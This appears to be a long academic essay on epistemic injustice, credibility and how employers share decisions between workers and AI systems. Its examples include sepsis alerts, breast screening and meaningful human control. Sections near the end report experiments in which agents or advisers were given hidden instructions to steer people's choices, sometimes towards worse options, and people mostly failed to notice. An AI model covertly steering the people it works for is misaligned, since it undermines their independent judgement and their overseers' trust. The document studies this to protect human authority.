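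But experts do not always defer wisely. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their earlier assessment. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. This count leaves out the times when they should have followed the AI and didn't, so it doesn't show that they would have done better without it.

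The objection therefore succeeds where the AI is more accurate and the worker knows nothing relevant that it lacks. She may still lose something she valued, but nobody has underrated her. (Whether accuracy should then settle who decides is a separate question.)

### Neutral rules, instruments and second opinions

Another objection is that a rule that applies to everyone expresses no prejudice. A protocol that requires all staff to follow an alert does not single out women or immigrants.

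Even so, a neutral rule can favour some people. Rodgers gives the example of unfair dismissal in the United Kingdom, where the legal test is whether the employer acted reasonably in treating its reason as sufficient for dismissal. But the employer ran the investigation, holds the evidence and knows how to present its reasons in terms that a tribunal accepts. Courts also allow employers a range of reasonable responses, and in misconduct cases they apply this lenient test to both the investigation and the decision to dismiss. Employees have little opportunity to dispute the quality of the evidence.

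A hospital might likewise let anyone who can document their grounds override an alert. That is easy for a doctor with a laboratory result, but Beebe sometimes worries about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels, which is harder to document. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness* includes a category for this, contributory injustice, in which people force marginalised knowers' contributions through a dominant framework and do not take up their knowledge. Appeals can be unequal too. *Processual epistemic burdens and the struggles for recognition* (2026) argues that opaque algorithms and adversarial litigation force gig workers to become investigators, translators and litigants just to have their claims recognised.

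These replies show that neutral rules can be unfair, but unfairness is not quite the same as prejudice. If a rule really burdens everyone alike, it causes a harm but not an injustice, in Malone and colleagues' terms. Hart's case seems to be a harm of this kind. According to Scientific American, nobody involved acted in bad faith, yet his clinical objection at first came across as defiance.

A third objection is that a machine is not a speaker. A manager who trusts a thermometer over a worker's feeling that the room is warm hasn't chosen between two speakers, and perhaps neither has a hospital that follows an alert. But Fricker's account requires no rival speaker, because it concerns how much credibility the hearer gives the worker. A manager who trusts an instrument too much can give a worker too little credibility. Kay and colleagues accordingly hold that testimonial injustice involving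 algorithms requires a credibility excess, meaning that people believe the algorithm more than they should.

People sometimes overrate AI in this way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 84 students read identical reasoning and found it more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser. They also cite a 2024 study in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among those who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated on advice labelled as an AI's. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Some people have the opposite bias and abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms them.

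If people overrate AI compared with all human advisers, every worker may lose credibility. To be an injustice in Fricker's central sense, the loss would have to fall on some workers because of a marginalised identity, as it does on the female doctor, and being human is not one. Any disbelief also comes from people rather than the machine. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece and found that they tended to look past the technology and trace their concerns to managers, business models and organisational culture.

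Finally, one may object that checking someone's work is not disrespectful. Patients seek second opinions even when they admire their doctors. Malone and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that recognising a worker's epistemic agency does not require blind trust, and that scrutinising her reasons is a way of taking them seriously. They object to arrangements in which she may act only if the AI's answer matches hers.

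Less strict arrangements can have a similar effect. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when staff must justify every departure from a system at length, its output becomes the standard against which they must defend themselves. A hospital that wanted a real second opinion could ask nurses for a brief reason when they follow an alert as well as when they override one. It would also matter whom the hospital checks. If doctors and nurses made equally many errors on some task but only the nurses needed the AI's agreement, calling the requirement a routine check would not explain why it applied only to them.

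### Meaningful human control in medicine

In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) begin by asking what it takes for people to control an AI system, and conclude that epistemic justice is one of the requirements.

They hold that control requires more than a person who can intervene. The software, the staff and the rules together must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people (the tracking condition). At least one person must also understand what the system can really do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it (the tracing condition). They argue that epistemic injustice undermines tracking because it keeps some people's reasons out of the discussion, so those reasons cannot influence the decision. An organisation that wants meaningful control must therefore deal with the injustice.

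Their example is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its inputs are not fully public, but they reportedly include how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, which counts against people in rural areas. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain. Her record later turned out to include her pet's medication.

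Doctors formally decide whether to prescribe, but a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score may face legal liability and even lose the right to practise. Liability should normally encourage professionals to take responsibility for their decisions, but here it makes following the score the safest course. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that these doctors lose the capacity "to have their expertise matter in medical procedures", which is distinct from their ordinary rights as employees, such as privacy.

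Sometimes no particular person inflicts the injustice. People who expect others to dismiss them may leave things out, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think that patients with high scores are likely to do this, though they infer it from how clinicians treat such patients rather than measuring it. A nurse who has seen three objections fail might likewise keep the fourth to herself, and her manager could then take her silence for agreement with the software.

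The NarxCare case complicates the link between epistemic injustice and low status, because doctors have high status and nobody disregards their judgement out of prejudice against them. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio trace the doctors' loss to a different kind of injustice, in which managers judge medicine by its cost-efficiency and neglect patients' well-being. They therefore use "epistemic injustice" to cover more than Fricker's central case. Their standard of control is useful partly because one can apply it without proving prejudice, by asking whether a good reason would have changed the outcome. A good reason did change the outcome in Hart's hospital, but only by luck.

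### What could a right to decide rest on?

Competence alone is an unstable basis for a right to decide. If a nurse may make a decision only because she is the best judge of it, she loses that right as soon as a better judge is available, whether a person or a machine. Few workers could meet that standard even without AI. For example, hospitals let average doctors make diagnoses even when better ones work in the same hospital.

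Malone and colleagues seem to set a lower standard, since they describe the worker as an expert who is "sufficiently trustworthy". A nurse who meets that standard still meets it after the hospital buys a better AI. But meeting it only makes her eligible to decide, and there must be some further reason why her judgement should prevail when the AI is more likely to be right.

One possible wrong is a loss of autonomy. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people, but they argue that it can still undermine autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long history of smoking. He judges that it is probably not benign, but acts against that belief and discharges the patient because the software has classified the nodule as benign. They concede that this argument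 does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and trusts the software more than himself, because he may be following his own reasoning. They also argue that workplaces which keep treating the system as the authority can weaken workers' sense that they are entitled to decide at all.

However, autonomy is mainly a claim over one's own life. A nurse's autonomy gives her a strong claim to a say in her shifts, but a much weaker claim to a say in a patient's treatment, where the patient's autonomy matters more than hers.

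Accountability is a better reason to preserve workers' authority over decisions about other people. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who makes a high-stakes decision owes the people affected a justification specific to their case, so it is not enough to say that the system is usually right. A nurse can give such a justification only if she has formed her own view of the patient, and it would be unfair to demand one from her if she had no power to act on that view.

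The hospital cannot fairly hold the nurse responsible while the alert determines what she does. In the case that Becker's Hospital Review summarised, Beebe was close to this position. By her account, she risked discipline over an alert that she could not override alone. If a hospital took away both the decision and the responsibility, the nurse would have no complaint based on accountability, although the patient might reasonably ask who would explain his treatment to him.

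## Is trust scarce, and how can it be shared out fairly?

When a nurse's judgment conflicts with an alert about whether to start treatment, the hospital can follow only one of them. Malone and colleagues generalize from cases like this, arguing that trust, like a job, is a rivalrous good. When an employer or a patient comes to trust an AI system, someone else may be trusted less even though their work is no worse.

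Their example is a doctor who prescribes one treatment while a computer program recommends another that is incompatible with it. A patient who follows the program cannot also follow the doctor, however competent she is. Malone and colleagues conclude that such cases fall under what the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called the "circumstances of justice". These are the conditions under which questions of fair shares arise, chiefly that people make conflicting claims on things that are moderately scarce. People would not need a rule for dividing water, for example, if everyone could have as much as they wanted.

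Malone and colleagues grant that trust is not always rivalrous. A patient may trust several advisers on the same decision, or hedge by combining their conflicting advice into one plan. If a sepsis alert is disputed, a hospital could test the patient's blood and hold back the fluids until the results arrive. The claim that trust is rivalrous therefore covers only decisions in which accepting one recommendation means rejecting another. An employer can sometimes avoid such a choice by adding a third option.

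### Can credibility run out?

Philosophers have argued about whether credibility is a good that people can share out unfairly. Fricker (2007) argued that it is not, in *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book. She wrote that credibility "wears its proper distribution on its sleeve", because a hearer should match it to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. She also held that credibility is not generally finite. A plant manager who believes one technician's warning can believe the next technician's just as fully. On this view, a prejudiced hearer wrongs a speaker by insulting her as a knower, rather than by giving her less than her share.

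Yet in Fricker's main example, the jury could not believe both sides. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white woman in 1930s Alabama falsely accuses Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape, and an all-white jury convicts him despite clear evidence of his innocence. Fricker calls the trial "a zero-sum contest" between his word and hers.

In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, Lackey (2018) argues that credibility becomes scarce when two people disagree and no innocent mistake could explain the disagreement. If one friend says that a restaurant is open and another says that it is closed, one of them is wrong, but both may be perfectly credible, since anyone can make an innocent mistake. But if a woman reports that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he says that they had consensual sex several times, then believing either of them means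 disbelieving the other.

By this test, most disagreements between a nurse and an alert are like the one about the restaurant. She can be wrong about why a patient's pulse is fast without giving anyone a reason to doubt her competence. The chance to have one's answer acted on is scarce, and Malone and colleagues come close to this point when they write that "adoptions are rivalrous". Reliance is rivalrous in these cases, but the attitude of trust need not be. A hospital that follows the alert tonight can still regard the nurse as a competent judge, so scarcity does not excuse thinking less of her.

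Belief itself is still limited in one sense. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), which models testimony with Bayesian probability, finds two competing notions of credibility in the debate and argues that whether credibility is scarce depends on which one is meant. One such distinction is between how reliable a source is in general and how likely it is to be right about one contested question. Only the second has to be divided between sources. A manager may think that an AI is right 90% of the time and a nurse 80% of the time, and these figures need not add up to any particular total. But when the two give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their chances of being right in that case must add up to 100%.

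### When an AI gets too much credit

This division explains how believing one party too much can hurt another. José Medina, in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011), criticised Fricker for neglecting excesses of credibility, which he saw as undeserved privileges that contribute to injustice. As Dyck (2025) explains in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, Medina tied one person's excess to another's deficit because he thought judgements of credibility are always comparative, not because he thought credibility was scarce.

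A manager can therefore harm a nurse without underrating her general ability. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the software is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she is right in about 41% of cases. If the manager wrongly believes that the software is right 99% of the time, he will put that figure at about 4%, even though he estimates her overall accuracy correctly, and she will lose nearly every argument.

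Lackey describes the human version of this mistake, in which some male scientists rate their female colleagues accurately but overrate themselves, so they never accept what the women report. Lackey counts this as testimonial injustice because the men fail to give the women the standing they deserve relative to others.

Lackey finds a similar excess in how American courts treated medical experts. Doctors testified that if a baby had bleeding beneath the membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling, only shaking could have caused them. In 1996 a court convicted Audrey Edmunds on such testimony, although no witness claimed to have seen her shake the baby. Research from 2001 onwards showed that infections and other illnesses could also cause these symptoms. Lackey accepts giving expert testimony great weight but objects to letting it cancel all the other evidence. A hospital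 makes the same error if it acts on an alert regardless of what the nurse has found at the bedside.

Dyck's simulations suggest that giving some people too much credibility can do harm even when nobody gets too little. Simulated researchers choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better, and they update their beliefs using one another's reports. Everyone reports results correctly 85% of the time, but members of a dominant group treat their own group's reports as more reliable than that. The whole community then settles on the better treatment less often, because the dominant group overreacts to unlucky results. When the community does settle on the better treatment, it does so sooner, and the dominant group gets most of the benefit of that speed. The model contains no AI, but staff who treat a fallible alert as infallible could overreact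 in the same way.

David Coady's distributive account is mainly about knowledge rather than trust. *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010) added a second concept to Fricker's, which Dyck describes as injustice in the distribution of knowledge. A hospital could commit this kind of injustice by keeping the alert's error record from its nurses, who then could not tell when to resist the alert. This would be easy to put right, because managers lose nothing if nurses see the figures as well. Coady later rejected Fricker's view of credibility too, arguing that credibility is often scarce and that people compete for it.

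The dispute leaves Malone and colleagues with a narrower but defensible claim. Trust itself is not zero-sum, but reliance on incompatible answers is, and undeserved trust in an AI can deprive workers of influence they deserve. Their appeal to Rawls also needs adjusting because, as Lackey points out, questions of justice do not arise in how people rate most non-persons, including computers. A hospital that underrates its software may harm patients, but it does the software no injustice. The conflicting claims come from people, such as a nurse who wants her judgement to count, a patient who wants the right treatment, and a colleague who wants as much discretion as the nurse has.

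### Sharing decisions case by case

An employer can decide case by case whether to rely on the worker or the AI. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Both are right in 800 cases, only the worker in 60, only the AI in 110, and neither in 30. The worker is right in 860 cases and the AI in 910, so an employer who looks only at these totals may decide to always follow the AI.

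But the two disagree in only 170 cases. In the other 830, both are right or both are wrong, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so the choice between them makes no difference.

The AI is right in 110 of the 170 contested cases and the worker in 60. Drawing lots so that the AI settles 110 and the worker 60 would be a mistake, though it might seem fair. On average, it would produce about 92 right answers in these cases and 892 overall, fewer than always following the AI. Fricker's doubts about treating credibility as something to hand out in shares are well founded here.

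The employer can do better with information about each case. Suppose the AI gives a confidence score with every answer, and that its confidence is high in 100 of the disagreements and low in 70. Where its confidence is high, the AI is right in 85 cases and the worker in 15. Where its confidence is low, the worker is right in 45 and the AI in 25. If the employer follows the AI when its confidence is high and the worker when it is low, the number of correct answers is

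800 + 85 + 45 = 930

This is better than either could do alone, and the worker's judgement stands in 900 of the 1,000 cases. That count slightly overstates her influence, because the AI agreed with her in 830 of them. But the other 70 are disagreements that she would have lost under a rule of always following the more accurate party.

Her confidence can be informative too. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 cases where the AI's confidence is high, she has seen something the AI lacks and insists on her answer, and she is right in 14 of them. Letting her decide those 20 would raise the total from 930 to 938. Even if the AI is better on average, the employer gains by following her in any recognisable type of disagreement where she is right more than half the time.

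All of this requires the confidence scores to mean something. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, warns organisations not to confuse the confidence that an AI reports with how far they should trust it, which should depend mainly on evidence checked from outside the system. Dixon treats authority as an adjustable weight:

final decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

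Here α lies between 0 (ignore the AI) and 1 (follow it completely), and the reference is a process that the organisation has validated independently. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund in shares and the reference process recommends 40%, an α of 0.25 gives 45%. The organisation can't average yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a sepsis protocol, so for those it has to vary its reliance on the AI from case to case.

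Dixon's simulations also suggest that organisations should keep adjusting the weight. A policy that did so gave the best results when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that quickly fell back towards the reference process worked better. However, the reference in this model is a validated process, not a person, so a low α would not by itself give any worker more discretion.

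### Measuring appropriate reliance

In the example, the employer decided when to follow the AI. If the worker has the final say, researchers can measure how well she decides when to follow it. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures that researchers introduced in 2023. The worker answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer.

Relative AI reliance concerns the cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance concerns the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and it is the share in which she kept her answer. In the invented example, there are 110 cases in which right advice could correct her and 60 in which wrong advice could mislead her. If she always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it, her final score is

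correct answers = 800 + 110 × relative AI reliance + 60 × relative self-reliance

| How the worker uses the advice | Errors corrected by right advice | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0 of 110 (0%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 860 |
| Always follows it | 110 of 110 (100%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 910 |
| Follows it when the AI's confidence is high | 85 of 110 (77%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 930 |
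| Always knows which of them is right | 110 of 110 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 970 |

Accuracy alone can hide large differences. A worker who always follows the AI gets 910 cases right, but so does one who accepts 88 of the 110 helpful corrections and resists 22 of the 60 misleading ones. Only the two separate measures show that the second worker is exercising some judgement.

These measures leave out the 30 cases in which the worker and the AI made the same mistake. An older approach counts those cases as over-reliance on the AI, which seems wrong when the worker reached her answer before seeing any advice. The measures also do not distinguish good judgement from obedience. If an employer orders her to follow the AI whenever its confidence is high, she will score 77% and 75% without weighing the advice at all.

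There is also little evidence on how skilled workers perform. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, often recruited online, and about a third used a simulated AI. A nurse with ten years' experience may be better than a novice at spotting wrong advice, or more likely to reject correct advice.

### Breast screening

Breast screening shows how sharing by confidence or risk works in practice. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of the women screened have no cancer.

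In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), Leibig and colleagues tested one way of dividing this work, using past scans from Germany. In their simulation, the AI made the final decision when its confidence was high and referred the other scans to a radiologist. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But on scans from sites that had not supplied its training data, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the average radiologist and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more of the healthy women. The AI made the final decision on 63% of the scans.

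It can make sense to rely on the weaker party where its record is strong, as the invented employer relied on the less accurate worker in 70 disagreements. But the arrangement would also take nearly two-thirds of the scans away from radiologists altogether. It was only simulated on old scans, so the results could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult ones.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a milder arrangement on patients. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

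In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the trial's results after two years of follow-up. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support was no worse by this measure, but it did not show that AI reduced such cancers. Screening found 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the standard group, with nearly the same rate of false alarms (1.5% and 1.4%). Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support.

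Unlike the German simulation, the Swedish arrangement left a radiologist in charge of every scan, and the software determined only which women got a second reader. This is good evidence against a simple zero-sum view, because the software gained influence while radiologists kept the final decision and patients did at least as well. The result is also unusually good, since human-AI pairs often do worse than the better of the two alone.

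The trial does not prove that the radiologists kept all their real authority. Radiologists may look less carefully at a scan if they know that the software has given it a low score and that no colleague will check it. The marks on suspicious areas could also have steered their judgement. The trial tested the scores and marks together, so its results cannot separate their effects. The published outcomes also concern patients and workload, not how freely the radiologists decided.

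### What would a fair share be?

The most accurate way to share out decisions may still be unfair to some workers. An employer could apply at least three standards of fairness, which can conflict.

Proportional trust follows Fricker's advice to match credibility to the evidence. For decisions, this means relying on the worker or the software, whichever is more likely to be right in that type of case. This serves the patient or customer best, and no worker can complain that her employer has underrated her. But it does not protect her role in decisions if the software improves.

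Equal discretion means that an employer must give equally reliable groups of workers the same freedom to decide. For example, if nurses and doctors do a task equally well, a hospital cannot require only the nurses to get an AI's agreement on their decisions.

The two standards lead to different results when the AI is more accurate in one place than in another. Suppose the nurses on each of two wards face 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and would get 860 right. The AI would get 800 right on the first ward and 950 on the second, perhaps because it was trained on patients more like those there. If the hospital relies on the more accurate party on each ward, the nurses decide on the first and the AI on the second, and together they get 1,810 decisions right. The nurses on the second ward can fairly object that they are as good as their colleagues and have lost all their discretion.

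Treating the wards equally would mean fewer right answers, however. There would be 1,720 if the nurses decided on both wards and 1,750 if the AI did. Sharing decisions case by case would probably reduce these losses but not eliminate them. The hospital can at least explain the difference in treatment by citing the AI's record, which doesn't depend on who the nurses are. But if most of the nurses on the second ward were immigrants, the outcome would look just like discrimination from the outside, so the hospital should be ready to show the nurses the figures.

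A guaranteed minimum would let every worker who is good enough to decide keep some decisions, even where the AI has the better record. This conflicts with proportional trust whenever the AI would do better in the reserved cases, but how many right answers are lost depends heavily on which cases the employer reserves. Suppose the employer lets a worker decide 20 cases in which she and the AI disagree. If she would be right in 8 and the AI in 12, the guarantee leads to 4 fewer right answers. If she would be right in only 1 and the AI in 19, it leads to 18 fewer. A sensible employer would therefore reserve decisions on which the worker and the AI are about equally accurate.

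A guaranteed minimum can still leave workers with very unequal discretion. A hospital could meet a 5% minimum by letting every nurse settle 5% of her disagreements with the AI and every doctor 60%. Equal discretion could mean that nobody has any. Neither equal discretion nor dividing decisions by reliability protects a worker whose AI has the better record everywhere, which is a good reason to set the minimum first. The employer could then divide the remaining decisions by reliability, and investigate whenever equally reliable groups end up with very different amounts of discretion.

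Where an error could be fatal, the minimum could be a right to a prompt review by someone with the power to change the outcome, rather than a right to make the final decision. In the example of 1,000 cases, a worker who asked for a review every time she disagreed with a high-confidence answer would send the reviewer 100 cases and be correct in 15 of them.

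## Does having the final say mean the worker decides?

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists had the final say on every scan, but the results could not show how much the software's marks had influenced them. Researchers can measure this influence by changing the software's advice on the same case and checking whether the human decision changes. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with data analysts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the trial in October 2026.

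### An analysis settled by coin flips

The 50 participants were professionals in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour analysing invented data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The analysts faced five decisions, each with two defensible answers (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

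| Decision | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how results changed over time on farms with and without the service | Compare the two groups' results directly, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
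| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), any of the first four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. These technical choices could therefore determine whether the service passed.

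A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour for each analyst on each decision. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to promote its side but to stay honest, leave the data unaltered, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the first four decisions, the analysts ended up on the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The result would be the same if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions outright and had no effect on the other 28%, half of which would match its side by chance (72 + 14 = 86). Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the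 cases where the agent disagreed with them.

The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a weaker effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a group this small (p = 0.069). But the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for those four choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's advice about the service and still be led to a conclusion by its influence on the earlier choices.

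Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. They were not necessarily deceiving themselves. Someone who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give her reason without saying where she first heard it, and a good argument is just as good if it came from an AI. However, the coin flips imply that many of these analysts would have given the opposite reasons for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. A manager therefore could not use their explanations, even if sincere, to find out who had determined the result.

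The trial has important limits. It used a single task, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Just under a third had two years' analysis experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Since both answers were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst with no preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. Nobody worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so the trial cannot show that an AI is more influential than a confident co-worker. A nurse who has examined her patient and is sure he does not have sepsis may be much harder to sway. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect the analysts, but a trial of 50 people could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

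Ordinary agents aren't instructed to take sides, but they can still favor certain answers. When the researchers ran the agent without such instructions, it chose the same five answers in 91% of runs, although 32 combinations were possible. It may push those answers less when nobody tells it to. In the trial, coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly between the two sides, whereas in ordinary use the influence would all go in one direction. If 20 cooperatives each hired an analyst who used this agent, their matching reports could look like independent confirmation when they mostly reflected one model's tendencies.

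Employers would still have good reasons to want the agent. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The comparison is rough, because only 11 people worked without AI and they had chosen to. Even so, an employer who looks only for errors and delays would see an improvement and have no reason to ask who made the choices.

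### How an AI's preference becomes the worker's decision

The agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words, and did not need to deceive them. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. This framing narrows a worker's choice without forbidding anything. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. She can reject anyone on it, but that does not help her if the best applicant was left off.

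KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent also stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent's suggestion then became the default, which stood unless somebody objected.

Experience does not make people immune to the influence of a starting figure. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

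People's opinions of an AI adviser are a poor warning of bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of steering people towards worse options. In choices such as which fitness tracker to buy, preferences shifted towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points, but 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

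An AI that does the analysis also makes many small decisions. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

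This seems a sensible division of labour, and users who chose it were exercising their authority. But decisions about how to do something can determine the result. Even a technical choice, such as weighting farms by size, could push the cooperative's advisory service above or below the board's threshold. Checking such details takes work, since the agent took about ten actions per user instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100.

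The 70% figure may also overstate how much users decided, because it is better evidence of who stated a plan than of whose idea it was. If an agent argues for measuring yield per hectare and an analyst tells it to do so a few minutes later, a model reading the transcript could well attribute that planning decision to the analyst.

Finally, the agent writes the justification for the choice. People can discover that they disagree with a choice when they have to explain it. If the analyst had to write down unaided why she preferred yield per hectare, she might notice that she had no particular reason. When the agent has already written a good explanation, she can approve it without noticing this. A hospital that asks nurses to give reasons for their decisions will learn less from the answers if its software drafts them.

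Expertise offers more protection when there is a mistake to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals used the same agent for a data science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress so they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work closely. In the Anthropic trial, the same checks would have found nothing wrong with either answer. Even when errors are possible, skill does not always help. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

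### When disagreeing is slow or risky

The analysts could have rejected the agent's suggestions with little delay or risk to themselves, but many workers have employers who have made disagreement slow or dangerous.

Time pressure is the simplest example. Safahi (2026), in *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, recalls years of watching people review payments for fraud. They read the first case of the morning carefully, glanced at the fortieth, and by the hundredth were approving by reflex. They were conscientious, but they had learned that the system was usually right or that its errors were usually harmless. Some reviewers could stop a transaction only in principle. Their managers measured how many cases they processed, every hold drew a complaint, and nobody thanked them for a correct stop. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that more accurate software can make human review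 less careful.

A worker who needs permission to override faces a further delay. The news site MeriTalk reports that US Senator Ed Markey, introducing a bill on overrides, told a hearing about nurses who could not override clinical software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away". He also said that employers had punished healthcare workers for departing from an algorithm. Markey was relaying workers' accounts while arguing for his bill, but what he said fits what nurses reported in the National Nurses United survey. Even if the supervisor always agrees, the nurse has to leave her patient or wait, so she will probably ask only when she is nearly certain.

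The threat of discipline has a similar effect, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a probability q that an alert is wrong. Following a wrong alert would cost her F, and overriding a correct one would cost her D. If she considered only her own interests, she would override when

qF > (1 − q)D, or equivalently q > D / (D + F)

If the two mistakes have equally bad consequences for her, she overrides whenever the alert is more likely to be wrong than right. But suppose the protocol protects nurses who follow alerts, so that D is nine times F. She then overrides only if she is more than 90% sure the alert is wrong. If she is 80% sure, she follows it, even though four out of five such alerts are wrong. Many nurses would accept the risk of overriding for the patient's sake, but a hospital should not rely on that when its own rules determine D and F.

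A worker who follows the software may still be blamed when it is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

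Anyone who signs off on an AI's work can end up in this position. If the cooperative scrapped a service that had worked, its board would blame the analyst who signed the report. She would find it hard to defend herself, since her own explanation probably never mentioned the agent. A signature is normally evidence of independent judgement, but the trial suggests that this evidence is becoming weaker. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) cites research showing that human oversight policies often fail to prevent harm or to settle who is accountable.

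### A test of real authority

A UK parliamentary committee concluded in September 2026 that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

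These conditions suggest that a worker has real authority over a decision if she knows enough to judge it, forms her own view, and has the time and freedom to act on that view when it differs from the AI's. Missing any of these can leave her with authority in name only. Most of the analysts had enough knowledge and freedom but often did not form an independent view. Safahi's reviewers lacked time and freedom. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert, knew her patient and had formed her own view, but by her account she was not free to act on it. Telling her to think more critically would have been useless, and a stronger right to override the AI would not have solved the analysts' problem.

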